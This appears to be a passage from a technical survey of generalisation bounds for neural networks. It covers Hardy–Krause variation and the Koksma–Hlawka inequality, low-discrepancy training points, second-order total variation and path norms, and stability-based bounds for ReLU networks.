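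### Choosing the layer

Kawaguchi and colleagues write the loss on a labelled example z as f(T(z)). The map T returns the activations of a chosen layer together with the label, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and f computes the loss from them. The inequality then gives

generalisation gap ≤ (variation of f) · (discrepancy of the activations),

where the discrepancy compares the activations on the training set with their distribution on new data. This holds for each trained network and each training set, even if the examples are not independent draws. The number of other functions that the architecture could have represented does not matter. In this respect the theorem differs from the parallel bound that multiplies a Lipschitz constant by a Wasserstein distance only in how it measures roughness and distance.

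T can end anywhere between the raw input and the loss. If it ends early, f contains most of the network, and its variation may be very large. Ending T later makes f simple, but the discrepancy then depends on what the earlier layers have learned.

At the last hidden layer with squared error, f(t, y) = ½‖Wt − y‖², where W is the output matrix. This function is quadratic, so only single coordinates and pairs contribute to its variation. Kawaguchi and colleagues bound the variation by

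(M + 1) · Σ‖Wₗ‖₁ + Σ|Wₗ · Wₘ| + kM.

Here Wₗ holds the weights leaving hidden unit l, ‖Wₗ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and the second sum runs over all pairs of units. M is the largest possible error in any of the k outputs. For a network whose single output is the plain average of 512 activations, with labels between 0 and 1, every weight is 1/512 and M is 1. The bound on the variation is then 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5.

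If the activations are independent draws, their discrepancy is at most c√(d/n) with high probability, where d is the number of coordinates, n the number of examples and c a constant. With 512 units and 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 0.10. For the averaging network, this bounds the gap by 0.35c. The loss cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound is vacuous unless c is below about 1.4. For uniformly distributed activations, Kawaguchi and colleagues quote a bound with c = 10. At these sizes, that bound is about 1, the largest discrepancy any set of points can have.

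The factor √(d/n) grows slowly with dimension, whereas the mean squared discrepancy that Hickernell gives grows exponentially. But the variation can also grow exponentially, as the product of ten coordinates shows. With cross-entropy, mixed derivatives of every order are generally nonzero, so a layer of 512 units can contribute about 10¹⁵⁴ terms to the variation.

Reducing the dimension does not avoid the problem. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that a one-to-one map can place all the examples on a line, which makes d equal to 1. But neighbours on that line may have nothing in common, so the loss may jump up and down along it and have a huge variation.

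### Cross-terms as entanglement

Kawaguchi and colleagues interpret each cross-term as measuring how entangled a group of activations is. If each activation adds to the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, all the cross-terms vanish, and the variation is the sum of d single-coordinate terms. They suggest this partly supports the view that networks benefit from representing independent features in separate units.

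The cross-terms depend on the loss as well as the network. In the averaging network, each hidden unit adds its own amount to the output, whatever the others do, but squaring the error still creates a cross-term for every pair of units. These terms all vanish only if Wₗ · Wₘ is zero for every pair, so that no two units push the output in overlapping directions. With a single output, at most one unit could then have any effect.

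The measure also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but can create or remove cross-terms. This may be a drawback when features are spread over many units, though it follows from defining entanglement in terms of individual units.

### Activations learned from the training data

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that their inequality can hold with equality. Let T be the 0–1 loss and let f leave its value unchanged, so that the variation of f is 1. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of training examples and 5% of new ones. Then 98% of training examples have loss 0, compared with 95% of new examples, so the discrepancy is 0.03, which equals the generalisation gap. But calculating this discrepancy requires the error rate on new data, so here the theorem only restates the gap.

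A milder form of this circularity affects every hidden layer. The bound c√(d/n) requires the activations to be independent draws, but T depends on all the training examples. A network that memorises its training set could map the training images to one part of the cube and new images to another, which would make the discrepancy close to 1 however many examples there are.

To allow for this, Kawaguchi and colleagues propose applying the bound to a cover of all the maps T that training could have produced. The bound on the discrepancy then depends on the logarithm of the covering number. They sketch this step but do not calculate a value. For a late layer, the covering number must account for nearly all the weight matrices, so a norm-based estimate would bring back the product of spectral norms that the theorem avoids.

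The theorem allows the network to be evaluated on a separate test set, which makes the activations independent draws again. But a better bound then follows directly from the test error. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within 1.6 percentage points of the measured one with 99% confidence, without using the variation of the loss.

Using the raw input as T removes the dependence on training, but the bound is still vacuous in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, where a nearly perfect classifier misclassifies its training set once the noise is reversed. If the loss is close to 0 on correct outputs and close to 1 on clearly wrong ones, variation times discrepancy must be at least about 1 for the reversed set. The discrepancy varies little between draws from one distribution, so the original set has almost the same discrepancy and its bound is about as large.

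The theorem offers one explanation of why networks behave differently with true and random labels. Suppose the labels equal W*φ(x) plus noise, where φ(x) is the last hidden layer and W* is an unknown matrix. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that the variation of the loss then depends on the difference between the learned output matrix and W*, and is zero when the two are equal. For random labels, their bound depends on the size of the learned matrix instead. This suggests why the generalisation gap may be small when training finds the true relationship, but computing the difference requires knowing W*.

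### When the variation is infinite

Hardy–Krause variation is infinite for many simple functions. Let f equal 1 where t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 and 0 elsewhere, and divide the unit square into an m × m grid. Then 2m − 1 of the grid's squares lie along the diagonal boundary, and each adds 1 to the cross-term, so the sum grows without limit as m increases. A boundary parallel to an axis causes no such growth. Brandolini, Colzani and colleagues note in *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality* (2011) that the function equal to 1 on a convex polyhedron and 0 outside it has finite variation only if the polyhedron is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

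A classifier's decision boundaries are almost never parallel to the axes, so the variation is usually infinite when the loss is the 0–1 loss and T is a hidden layer. The theorem then gives no information. Aistleitner and Dick warn that even the slightest deformation can turn a function of small variation into one of infinite variation.

ReLU can cause the same problem without any jump. Mishra and Rusch (2020), in *Enhancing accuracy of deep learning algorithms by training with low-discrepancy sequences*, report a result by Art Owen from 2005 about the function

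max(t₁ + … + t_d − ½, 0)ʳ.

Its variation is infinite once d ≥ r + 2, because a grid of spacing 1/m has on the order of m^(d − 1) cells along the kink, and each contributes on the order of 1/mʳ. Their sum is of order m^(d − 1 − r), which grows without limit as m increases if d − 1 − r ≥ 1. A single ReLU unit corresponds to r = 1, so its variation is infinite with three or more inputs.

With d = 3 and r = 1, this function has Lipschitz constant √3 but infinite Hardy–Krause variation. A Lipschitz constant always bounds the variation in one dimension, but not in three or more. For ReLU networks, the result also restricts the choice of T. If another ReLU layer follows the chosen one, f can have kinks at an angle to the axes, so in practice the variation is sure to be finite only for the last hidden layer with a smooth loss.

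Brandolini and colleagues offer a partial remedy for functions that are smooth inside a region and zero outside. Their inequality measures the variation of the smooth function alone and accounts for the region's shape in the discrepancy, which then compares the share of sample points in the part of the region inside each box with the probability of that part. One of those boxes is the whole cube. For the 0–1 loss, the region is the set of inputs that the network misclassifies, so the comparison for the whole cube is the generalisation gap itself and the bound is circular. The inequality also multiplies the bound by factors that grow exponentially with dimension.

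### The dual-cutout experiment

Kawaguchi and colleagues use their theory to motivate a training method for image classifiers. They assume that each image comes from its label and hidden variables that don't affect the label, such as lighting or object position. Taking these variables as T avoids the problem of learned activations, because the variables don't depend on training. The bound for each class contains the variation of the loss with respect to the hidden variables, so a network that ignores them should have a smaller gap.

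An earlier method, cutout, blanks out a random square in each training image. The new method, dual-cutout, makes two cutout copies of the same image and adds the squared distance between the network's predicted probabilities for them to the loss. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a 28-layer residual network five times with each method. The table gives the average test error.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
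|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.79% | 19.85% | 2.47% |
| Cutout | 3.19% | 18.13% | 2.23% |
| Dual-cutout | 2.61% | 17.54% | 2.06% |

Dual-cutout made 18% fewer errors than cutout on CIFAR-10 and 3% fewer on CIFAR-100. The method evidently helps, but these results are weak evidence for the theory. Kawaguchi and colleagues could not measure the variation because the hidden variables are unknown. The table also gives the test error, while the theorem concerns the difference between test and training error.

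A small penalty does not imply a small variation either. The function 0.01 · sin(100t₁) · sin(100t₂) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its cross-term is about 40. With the 0–1 loss, the variation is zero if the prediction never depends on the hidden variables, but usually infinite if it changes anywhere, so reducing the dependence without eliminating it usually doesn't improve the bound. Other researchers had already trained networks to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image because the correct label stays the same, and the improvement is equally consistent with this simpler explanation.

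### Choosing training points with low discrepancy

Mishra and Rusch apply the inequality where its assumptions are easier to meet. Engineers often train a network to replace a computationally intensive simulation, such as a calculation of the drag on a wing. Because they choose the simulation's inputs, they can space them more evenly than random draws would. Mishra and Rusch use Sobol sequences, a standard construction of low-discrepancy points.

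T is now simply the raw input, and its distribution is known. The discrepancy does not depend on the trained network, so no covering argument is necessary. For N random points, the discrepancy is of order 1/√N. For low-discrepancy points in d dimensions, it is at most

C · (ln N)ᵈ/N.

Ignoring the logarithm, ten times as many points reduce this by a factor of ten, instead of about three.

The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. With six inputs and 1,024 points, (ln N)ᵈ/N is about 108, while 1/√N is 0.03. If the constants are equal, (ln N)ᵈ/N becomes the smaller of the two only at about 10²⁰ points. Mishra and Rusch still expect an advantage from roughly 2ᵈ points, or 64 for six inputs, and accept that the bound may be a severe overestimate.

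The bound may be pessimistic because it covers the worst function for each N. Owen and Pan (2021), in *An open question about powers of log(𝒏) in quasi-Monte Carlo*, ask whether any single fixed function needs those powers of the logarithm as the number of points grows. An answer would not establish whether the bound is pessimistic for neural networks, because training produces a different function for each N.

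The size of the variation also matters. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* (2024) gives an error of order σ/√n for n random points, where σ is the function's standard deviation, and of order V/n up to logarithms for n low-discrepancy points, where V is the variation. If we ignore the logarithms and constants, the guarantee for low-discrepancy points is better only when n exceeds (V/σ)², which is 10,000 when V is 100 times σ.

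Mishra and Rusch require activation functions with at least d continuous derivatives, such as the sigmoid or tanh, so that the network's variation is finite. They tested this condition on a smooth function of three inputs, training 100 one-hidden-layer networks per setting. When they trained on Sobol points, the error of sigmoid networks fell faster than 1/N, while the error of ReLU networks was much larger, about the same as that of sigmoid networks trained on random points. This is consistent with ReLU networks having infinite variation, though an infinite upper bound does not by itself imply a large error.

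The next table gives the approximate rates in the other experiments, all with sigmoid units. A rate of r means the error falls as N^(−r).

| Quantity to predict | Inputs | Rate, Sobol points | Rate, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of six sine waves | 6 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Range of a projectile | 7 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Price of a financial option | 5 | 0.9 | not given |
| Price of a financial option | 9 | 0.5, then 0.7 beyond 512 points | not given |
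| Drag on an aerofoil | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Drag on an aerofoil | 10 | 0.56 | not given |
| Lift of an aerofoil | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The advantage in rate shrinks with dimension, as expected from the logarithmic factor. The airflow in the aerofoil problems can also contain shock waves, which could make the variation infinite and violate the assumptions. Even with 20 inputs, where the rates were equal, Sobol points gave the same accuracy with about a fifth of the data.

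For most of these comparisons, Mishra and Rusch reported the best network trained on Sobol points but an average over 100 training runs on random points, which favours the Sobol results. When they repeated the projectile experiment with averages for both, the Sobol networks still had a rate of 1 and a much smaller error. Sobol points also lowered the training error in that experiment, which the theorem doesn't explain, so not all of the improvement comes from a smaller generalisation gap.

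The derivation of the rate also has a gap. Mishra and Rusch treat the constant in their final bound as independent of N, but it includes the variation of the trained network, which can change as N grows. The error is guaranteed to fall at the stated rate only if that variation stays bounded.

### Later uses in scientific computing

*Convergence analysis of a quasi-Monte Carlo-based deep learning algorithm* (2022) proves a bound of this kind for a whole class of smooth networks. It studies the deep Ritz method, which solves a differential equation by training a network to minimise an integral. The method estimates the integral from the integrand's values at chosen points, so the Koksma–Hlawka inequality again limits the error. Because one bound on the variation covers every network in the class, the constant no longer depends on which network the training produces.

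In *Discretization Invariant Networks for Learning Maps between Neural Fields* (2022), the inputs are functions, such as an image stored as a continuous field instead of a grid of pixels. The relevant points are the positions where the network samples the field, not the training examples. The relevant dimension is therefore that of the field's domain, which is 2 for an image, so low-discrepancy points are useful here even though the space of all images has thousands of dimensions.

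In *Predicting Ground State Properties*, Wanner, Lewis and colleagues (2024) use the inequality for networks that predict properties of a quantum system in its lowest-energy state. They prove that the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of qubits, the system's basic units. Their model sums the outputs of many small networks, each of which receives only the parameters describing one neighbourhood of the system. Each network's input dimension therefore stays the same as the system grows.

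The guarantee assumes that the mixed derivatives of the system's energy operator are bounded, that the training inputs come from a smooth distribution in which separate neighbourhoods are independent, and that training succeeds. Wanner and colleagues tested the model on systems of up to 45 qubits, and it predicted more accurately than earlier methods.

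## Bounds from the total change in a network's slope

A single ReLU unit with three or more inputs has infinite Hardy–Krause variation, so bounds based on that measure rarely apply to ReLU networks as functions of their raw inputs. Second-order total variation, the total change in a function's slope, suits these networks better because it is finite for every ReLU network with one hidden layer and can be computed from the weights with a short formula.

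### Adding up the changes in slope

For a function f of one variable, second-order total variation is the total variation of the slope. If f is smooth, this is the integral of |f″|. If f is piecewise linear, it is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks. For example, |x| has second-order total variation 2 because its slope changes from −1 to 1. A straight line has second-order total variation 0, however steep it is.

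A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σvₖ · ReLU(wₖx − bₖ) + cx + c₀,

where cx + c₀ is a direct linear connection from input to output, known as a skip connection. Unit k switches on or off at x = bₖ/wₖ, and the slope of f changes there by vₖ|wₖ|. If no two units switch at the same point, the second-order variation is

Σ|vₖ| · |wₖ|.

When units share a kink, their slope changes can cancel. In the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the slope changes at zero are 1 and −1. The sum of the absolute weight products is 2, but the function is x, which has no kink and therefore a second-order variation of 0. Merging units that share a kink makes the formula correct.

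A zigzag on the unit interval that alternates between slopes 1 and −1 has Lipschitz constant 1 and total variation 1, however often it turns. Each turn changes the slope by 2, so the second-order variation is 2k for k turns, or 2,000 for 1,000 turns.

Conversely, limiting both the second-order variation and the overall tilt of a function limits its Lipschitz constant. On the unit interval, the average slope is f(1) − f(0), and the slope at any point differs from this average by at most the second-order variation. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most |f(1) − f(0)| plus the second-order variation. A function with a jump has neither a Lipschitz constant nor a finite second-order variation, so most results based on this measure concern regression, where the output is a number rather than a class.

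### Several inputs and the Radon transform

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, measure the change in slope of a function of d inputs through its Radon transform. This transform replaces f by its integrals over flat slices of the input space, which are lines for two inputs and planes for three. A CT scanner measures integrals of this kind. Each slice consists of the points with u · x = t, where u is a direction of length 1 and t an offset. Writing Rf(u, t) for the integral over that slice, the second-order variation is

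c · ∫∫ |∂ₜ² Λ Rf(u, t)| dt du.

The constant c depends only on d. The filter Λ is a further derivative of order d − 1 with respect to t, which undoes the smoothing caused by integrating over the slices. With one input there is no smoothing to undo, and the formula reduces to the integral of |f″|.

The formula looks forbidding, but it is simple for a ReLU unit. The output of such a unit has a kink along the slice wₖ · x = bₖ and is linear on either side of it. After the transform, the filter and the two derivatives, all that remains is a spike at one direction and offset. The integral counts each spike by its size, so for a network in which no two units share a slice the result is

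Σ|vₖ| · ‖wₖ‖.

The two-input network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has second-order variation √2 + √2, or about 2.83, and Lipschitz constant 2. The second-order variation is always at least the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network without the skip connection, because a unit with weights of length 1 has Lipschitz constant 1.

Functions of many inputs can have the same Lipschitz constant but very different second-order variation. The function |x₁| has Lipschitz constant 1 and a kink only where x₁ = 0, and its second-order variation is 2 in any dimension. The function ‖x‖, the distance from the origin, also has Lipschitz constant 1, but building it from ReLU units takes kinks in every direction. Its second-order variation is about √(2πd) for d inputs, or about 25 for 100 inputs. Parhi and Nowak show that second-order variation can be finite for functions that vary in all directions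 if they have about d + 1 derivatives, and for functions with only two derivatives if they vary along a single direction.

### Weight decay and the representer theorem

The sum Σ|vₖ| · ‖wₖ‖ is a version of the path norm that uses the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights. Weight decay penalises this sum indirectly, by adding (λ/2) · Σ(vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²) to the training loss. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant does not change the function, so training can lower the penalty this way until |vₖ| and ‖wₖ‖ are equal, when half the sum of their squares equals their product. For example, a unit with |vₖ| = 1 and ‖wₖ‖ = 4 contributes 8.5 to the half-sum, and rescaling both to 2 lowers the contribution to 4, which is the product.

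Parhi and Nowak use this to say what a network trained with weight decay is looking for. Consider the problem of minimising

training loss + λ · (second-order variation of f)

over all functions f with finite second-order variation, whether or not a network computes them. Their representer theorem states that at least one solution is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, a skip connection and at most n − (d + 1) hidden units, where n is the number of training examples. For data the size of CIFAR-10 that is 46,927 units. A network at least this wide, trained with weight decay to the lowest possible loss, therefore solves a problem posed over an infinite-dimensional space of functions. The theorem requires a convex loss, and the equivalence leaves biases and the skip connection out of the weight decay.

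The penalty adds up the sizes of spikes, so it favours solutions with few units, much as penalising the sum of absolute coefficients in a regression favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. With one input, the solution is a piecewise linear function, and training positions its joints to fit the data. Statisticians have known this case since the 1970s. The theorem covers only solutions with the lowest possible loss. The training problem is not convex, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

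### An error rate that resists high dimension

Suppose the labels are the values of an unknown function plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and the function's second-order variation is at most C. Parhi and Nowak fit the data by least squares under the same limit C. They prove that the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true function is of order

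n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors, and that no other method has a better worst case apart from those factors. The exponent is 4/5 for one input and falls towards 1/2 as d grows.

A rough calculation shows why the exponent never drops below 1/2. A function with second-order variation C is, apart from its linear part, a weighted combination of ReLU units whose weights add up to C in absolute value. The sampling argument behind Maurey's sparsification lemma shows that an average of K randomly drawn units has a squared error of order C²/K in any dimension. Estimating about dK parameters from n noisy labels adds an error of order σ²dK/n. Choosing K to minimise the sum gives a total error of order Cσ√(d/n), so the dimension d appears as a factor but does not change the exponent of n.

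Choosing the units well gives a smaller error than drawing them at random, because units with similar directions and offsets can replace one another. With K well-chosen units, the squared error is of order K^(−(d+3)/d). Balancing this against K/n gives K = n^(d/(2d+3)) and exactly the rate in the theorem.

Linear methods, such as kernel regression, cannot match this rate. Their predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so they cannot move their kinks to where the labels show a change in slope. Parhi and Nowak prove that the worst-case error of a linear method is at least of order n^(−3/(d+3)). The table shows how much each rate falls with ten times as many examples.

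| Inputs | Networks with weight decay | Linear methods, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 6.3 | factor of 5.6 |
| 10 | factor of 3.7 | factor of 1.7 |
| 100 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 1.07 |

Parhi and Nowak call their rate "immune" to the curse of dimensionality, but the theorem's unstated constant depends on d, and so does C for many natural functions, as the example of ‖x‖ shows. Much of the resistance to dimension comes from assuming small second-order variation, which requires a function of 100 inputs to be either very smooth or nearly constant in most directions. The result gives a strong reason to prefer networks to kernels for such functions, but it doesn't establish that learning from photographs or sentences involves them.

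### Deeper networks

For deep networks, Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, use the path norm summed over individual routes from input to output, which they call the total path variation, V. They show that one can rewrite every ReLU network so that the absolute weights into each unit sum to 1 and the inputs are multiplied by V at the start. This works because ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for positive a, which allows weights to move from one layer to another.

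A bound on the Rademacher complexity then takes little work. The rewritten network only forms signed averages and applies ReLU, so Barron and Klusowski can remove its layers with the exponential method of Golowich and colleagues, and L layers add only a term L ln 2. At the input, only 2d functions remain, namely each coordinate and its negative, multiplied by V. For inputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is therefore at most

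V · √(2(L ln 2 + ln(2d))/n).

The width of the hidden layers does not appear in the bound. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, the factor multiplying V is 0.022 for five layers and 0.042 for fifty.

V can also be much smaller than a product of layer norms. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights 10 and 0.1, each from its own input, and outgoing weights 0.1 and 10. The weights along each route multiply to 1, so V = 2. Bounding the layers separately gives 101, the largest incoming weight (10) times the sum of the outgoing weights (10.1). This difference may help explain why the path norm did better than spectral complexity in Jiang and colleagues' ranking tests.

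For ordinary networks, however, V is very large. In a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 512 units, one output and random normal weights with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit, V averages about 13 million, which gives a complexity bound of about 280,000. A stack of k copies of the network that computes x has V = 2ᵏ, the same as its product bound. Adding up absolute values along routes removes some of the overestimate that arises between layers, but it ignores cancellation between positive and negative routes.

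The link between weight decay and the path norm also changes with depth. In a chain of k weights with product p, the smallest average of the squared weights is |p|^(2/k). For p = 100, this minimum penalty is 100 with two weights, 10 with four and about 2.5 with ten. A function's representation cost is the smallest penalty at which a network of a given depth can compute it. With one hidden layer, this cost is the function's second-order variation, apart from the linear part. In deeper networks, large slope changes add relatively little to it.

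Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, avoid this mismatch by changing the penalty. They consider compositions of maps that each have finite second-order variation, and penalise the sum of the maps' norms. These norms also include the size of the linear part. One solution is again a ReLU network, now a deep one, with skip connections between layers and weight matrices of limited rank. The user fixes the number of layers and the ranks in advance. This result gives the form of the best fit but no error rate, whereas *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* bounds the Rademacher complexity of a deep class.

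Finding the smallest path norm with which a network can represent a given function is hard in general. With one hidden layer it is enough to merge units that share a kink, if the linear part carries no penalty. Two hidden layers already lead to an NP-hard problem, as a standard puzzle about graphs shows. The puzzle asks for a division of the graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each node i a variable xᵢ, and let

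f(x) = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| − P · Σ max(|xᵢ| − 1, 0),

where the first sum runs over the edges and P exceeds the number of edges at any node. One hidden layer can compute f. The second sum keeps the best values of xᵢ between −1 and 1, and the first is largest when every xᵢ is 1 or −1, so the maximum of f is twice the largest number of edges between the groups. The two-hidden-layer network ReLU(f(x) − 2c) is therefore zero everywhere exactly when no division separates more than c edges. The smallest path norm is zero in that case and positive otherwise, so a program that computed it would solve the puzzle. A generalisation bound can use the path norm of the trained network itself, but nobody can easily tell how far that lies above the minimum.

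### Learnable activation functions

Second-order variation can also control the activation functions themselves. Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant*, let training choose a separate activation function σ for every unit, with a penalty on

‖σ‖ = (second-order variation of σ) + |σ(0)| + |σ(1)|.

By the argument about average slope, the Lipschitz constant of σ is at most ‖σ‖. Finite second-order variation is a stricter condition than having a Lipschitz constant. For example, the function equal to x · sin(ln x) for positive x and 0 elsewhere has Lipschitz constant √2, but its slope keeps oscillating as x approaches zero from the right. It therefore lacks the right-hand slope at zero that gradient descent would need. Every function with finite second-order variation has one-sided slopes at every point.

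Aziznejad and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product, over all layers, of

‖W‖_F · Σ‖σₙ‖,

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the layer's weight matrix and the sum runs over its units. They also prove that training with this penalty has an optimal solution in which every activation function is piecewise linear, with no more kinks than there are training examples. ReLU and leaky ReLU are special cases with one kink.

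The bound is a very loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant. For ReLU, ‖σ‖ is 2, because the slope changes by 1 and σ(1) = 1. A layer of 100 ReLU units therefore contributes a factor of 200, although the layer's true constant is 1. Replacing the sum with the square root of the sum of squares is also valid and lowers the factor to 20. Aziznejad and colleagues keep the sum because it removes many kinks from the activation functions, making them simpler. They acknowledge that their penalty only keeps the true constant from exceeding a certain range. The method is better suited to regularising a network during training than to certifying its predictions afterwards.

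### Large steps in gradient descent

The step size of gradient descent partly explains why networks often generalise without weight decay. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic. If its curvature in some direction is λ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so gradient descent overshoots by more each time and leaves the minimum. It can settle only at stable minima, where the largest curvature is at most 2/η. In practice, the curvature often rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability.

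Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove that stability limits second-order variation for networks with one input and one hidden layer. A unit with a large weight product that is active on many examples makes the outputs very sensitive to its weights, and this sensitivity shows up as curvature of the loss. For inputs between −r and r, with r at least 1, the resulting bound is

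∫|f″(x)| · g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + r · (root-mean-square training error).

Larger steps therefore force smoother functions. The weight g(x) is the smaller of two values computed from the training inputs, one for each side of x. The value for the right-hand side is the squared share of inputs greater than x, times their average distance from x, times √(1 + m²), where m is the mean of those inputs. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9, so the bound allows a kink at 0.9 to be about 800 times as sharp as one at the centre.

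A stable network therefore cannot fit noisy labels exactly. If the n inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise of size σ, neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of order 1/n. A network that fits them exactly must change slope by about σn at each of the n points, for a total of about σn². Gradient descent can settle on such a function only if the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller.

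Qiao and colleagues turn the limit on variation into a generalisation bound for the part of the input range where g stays above a fixed positive value, which can be the middle two thirds if the inputs are evenly spread. There, the logarithm of the covering number for functions with bounded second-order variation is of order ε^(−1/2) at resolution ε. The generalisation gap is then at most of order ε + ε^(−1/4) · n^(−1/2), and the best choice of ε gives n^(−2/5). If the network also fits the labels at least as well as the true function does, its squared error against the true function is of order n^(−4/5), the optimal rate for one input variable. These results don't rely on weight decay. Linear methods have a slower rate, which Qiao and colleagues give as n^(−2/3), though Parhi and Nowak's formula implies n^(−3/4).

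Qiao and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 30 noisy values of a tent-shaped function. Gradient descent found a function with few kinks when the step size was 0.4, but followed the noise when it was 0.01. The error was lowest at intermediate step sizes, because very large steps exclude functions with as much change in slope as the tent. Many units in the large-step networks had moved their kinks outside the range of the data, so they no longer bent the function within that range.

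### Neural shattering in high dimensions

The weak control near the edge of the data becomes a serious problem when the inputs have many dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the weighted bound to d-dimensional inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. A unit whose kink lies 0.5 from the centre has a weight g about 7 times smaller than a unit with a central kink when d = 1, and about 340 times smaller when d = 10. When d = 10, that unit is active on only about 4% of the inputs, so large weights on it hardly affect the curvature of the loss.

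A high-dimensional ball also has room for many such units, because most of its volume lies near the surface (for d = 10, 65% lies beyond radius 0.9) and the number of separate caps that hyperplanes can cut off grows exponentially with d. Gradient descent can therefore arrive at a network in which each unit has large weights and responds to only a few training examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

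For stable networks with d inputs and n examples, the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, ten times as many examples lower this bound by only about 10%. Liang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) by giving every cap its own unit, which a learner can detect only from examples inside that cap. For comparison, they give a rate of n^(−1/4) for networks with small norms, and Barron and Klusowski's complexity bound implies n^(−1/2) when V stays fixed. Even with one input, including the edges of the data slows the guaranteed rate for the squared error from n^(−4/5) to n^(−4/11), and no method can guarantee better than n^(−1/2) for the whole class.

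Liang and colleagues tested the prediction on a linear target function with noise of variance 1, using n = 32 to 512 examples. With five inputs, the error fell only as about n^(−0.1) without weight decay, but faster than n^(−0.5) with it. In another test with ten inputs, 512 examples and 2,048 hidden units, training with a large step size produced units that were active on at most 10% of the data, and the error was 1.105. With weight decay and a much smaller step size, the error was 0.055. The paper labels these figures as training errors in one place, but they are consistent with its explanation only if they measure error against the noise-free target, where a value near 1 means the network has memorised the noise.

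The experiments favour weight decay in two ways. Their target is linear, so it has no second-order variation and the penalty pulls the network towards the right answer. They also change the step size together with the weight decay, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. The shattering is still visible in the units' activity, and it matches the construction in the proof.

### How the data and the architecture change the rate

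Real data do not fill a ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) relates the strength of the guarantee to how easily a hyperplane can cut off a small group of examples, measured by half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, so it is close to ½ at the centre of a symmetric cloud and close to 0 at the edge. A unit whose kink passes through a point of depth T must be active on at least a share T of the examples, which gives a lower bound on its weight g. The generalisation gap is then at most the probability that an example falls in the shallow region plus, for the deep region, a term of the kind Parhi and Nowak derive.

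If the data lie on a limited number of flat m-dimensional pieces in a much higher-dimensional space, the bound is of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of examples. The exponent now depends on m instead of the number of pixels. The bound still shrinks slowly, since for m = 5, ten times as many examples lower it by about 15%.

Data on the surface of a sphere are the worst case, because a hyperplane can separate any single example from all the others. To fit a label y on an isolated example at distance ε from the hyperplane, a unit needs a weight product of |y|/ε. The weighted variation multiplies this product by g, which is about √2 · ε/n², so ε cancels and the unit adds about √2 · |y|/n². With one unit per example, the n units add about 1.4/n in total for labels of size 1. Liang and colleagues construct stable networks that fit every label on such data, even random labels, so stability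 alone gives no useful guarantee there.

This result does not explain why convolutional networks generalise well on images, which common preprocessing places close to a sphere. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, attribute this to the fact that a convolutional unit processes only small patches of the input. Its curvature therefore depends on how easily a hyperplane can isolate a patch from all the other patches. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and patches of m coordinates, they obtain a gap of order n^(−1/6 + O(m/d)). When m is small compared with d, the exponent is close to −1/6 in any dimension, whereas fully connected networks have no guarantee on the same data.

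The choice of patches can undo the benefit. In one example, the data are points (z₁, z₂, z₃) on an ordinary sphere, with two zeros inserted after each coordinate to give nine inputs. Patches of three neighbouring inputs have the form (z₁, 0, 0) and all lie on a line. Patches that take every third input recover the whole point (z₁, z₂, z₃), which lies on the sphere. Liang and colleagues prove that when single hyperplanes can isolate the patches, a stable convolutional network can also fit arbitrary data exactly. In CIFAR-10 images, they found that patches of the usual sizes cluster closely and are hard to isolate this way.

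All these results on step size concern networks with one hidden layer trained by plain gradient descent. In a deeper network, each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs, so the weight g depends on the geometry of data that change throughout training. A bound for deeper networks would have to track that geometry across layers as the network's parameters change, which Liang, Singh and colleagues leave to future work.
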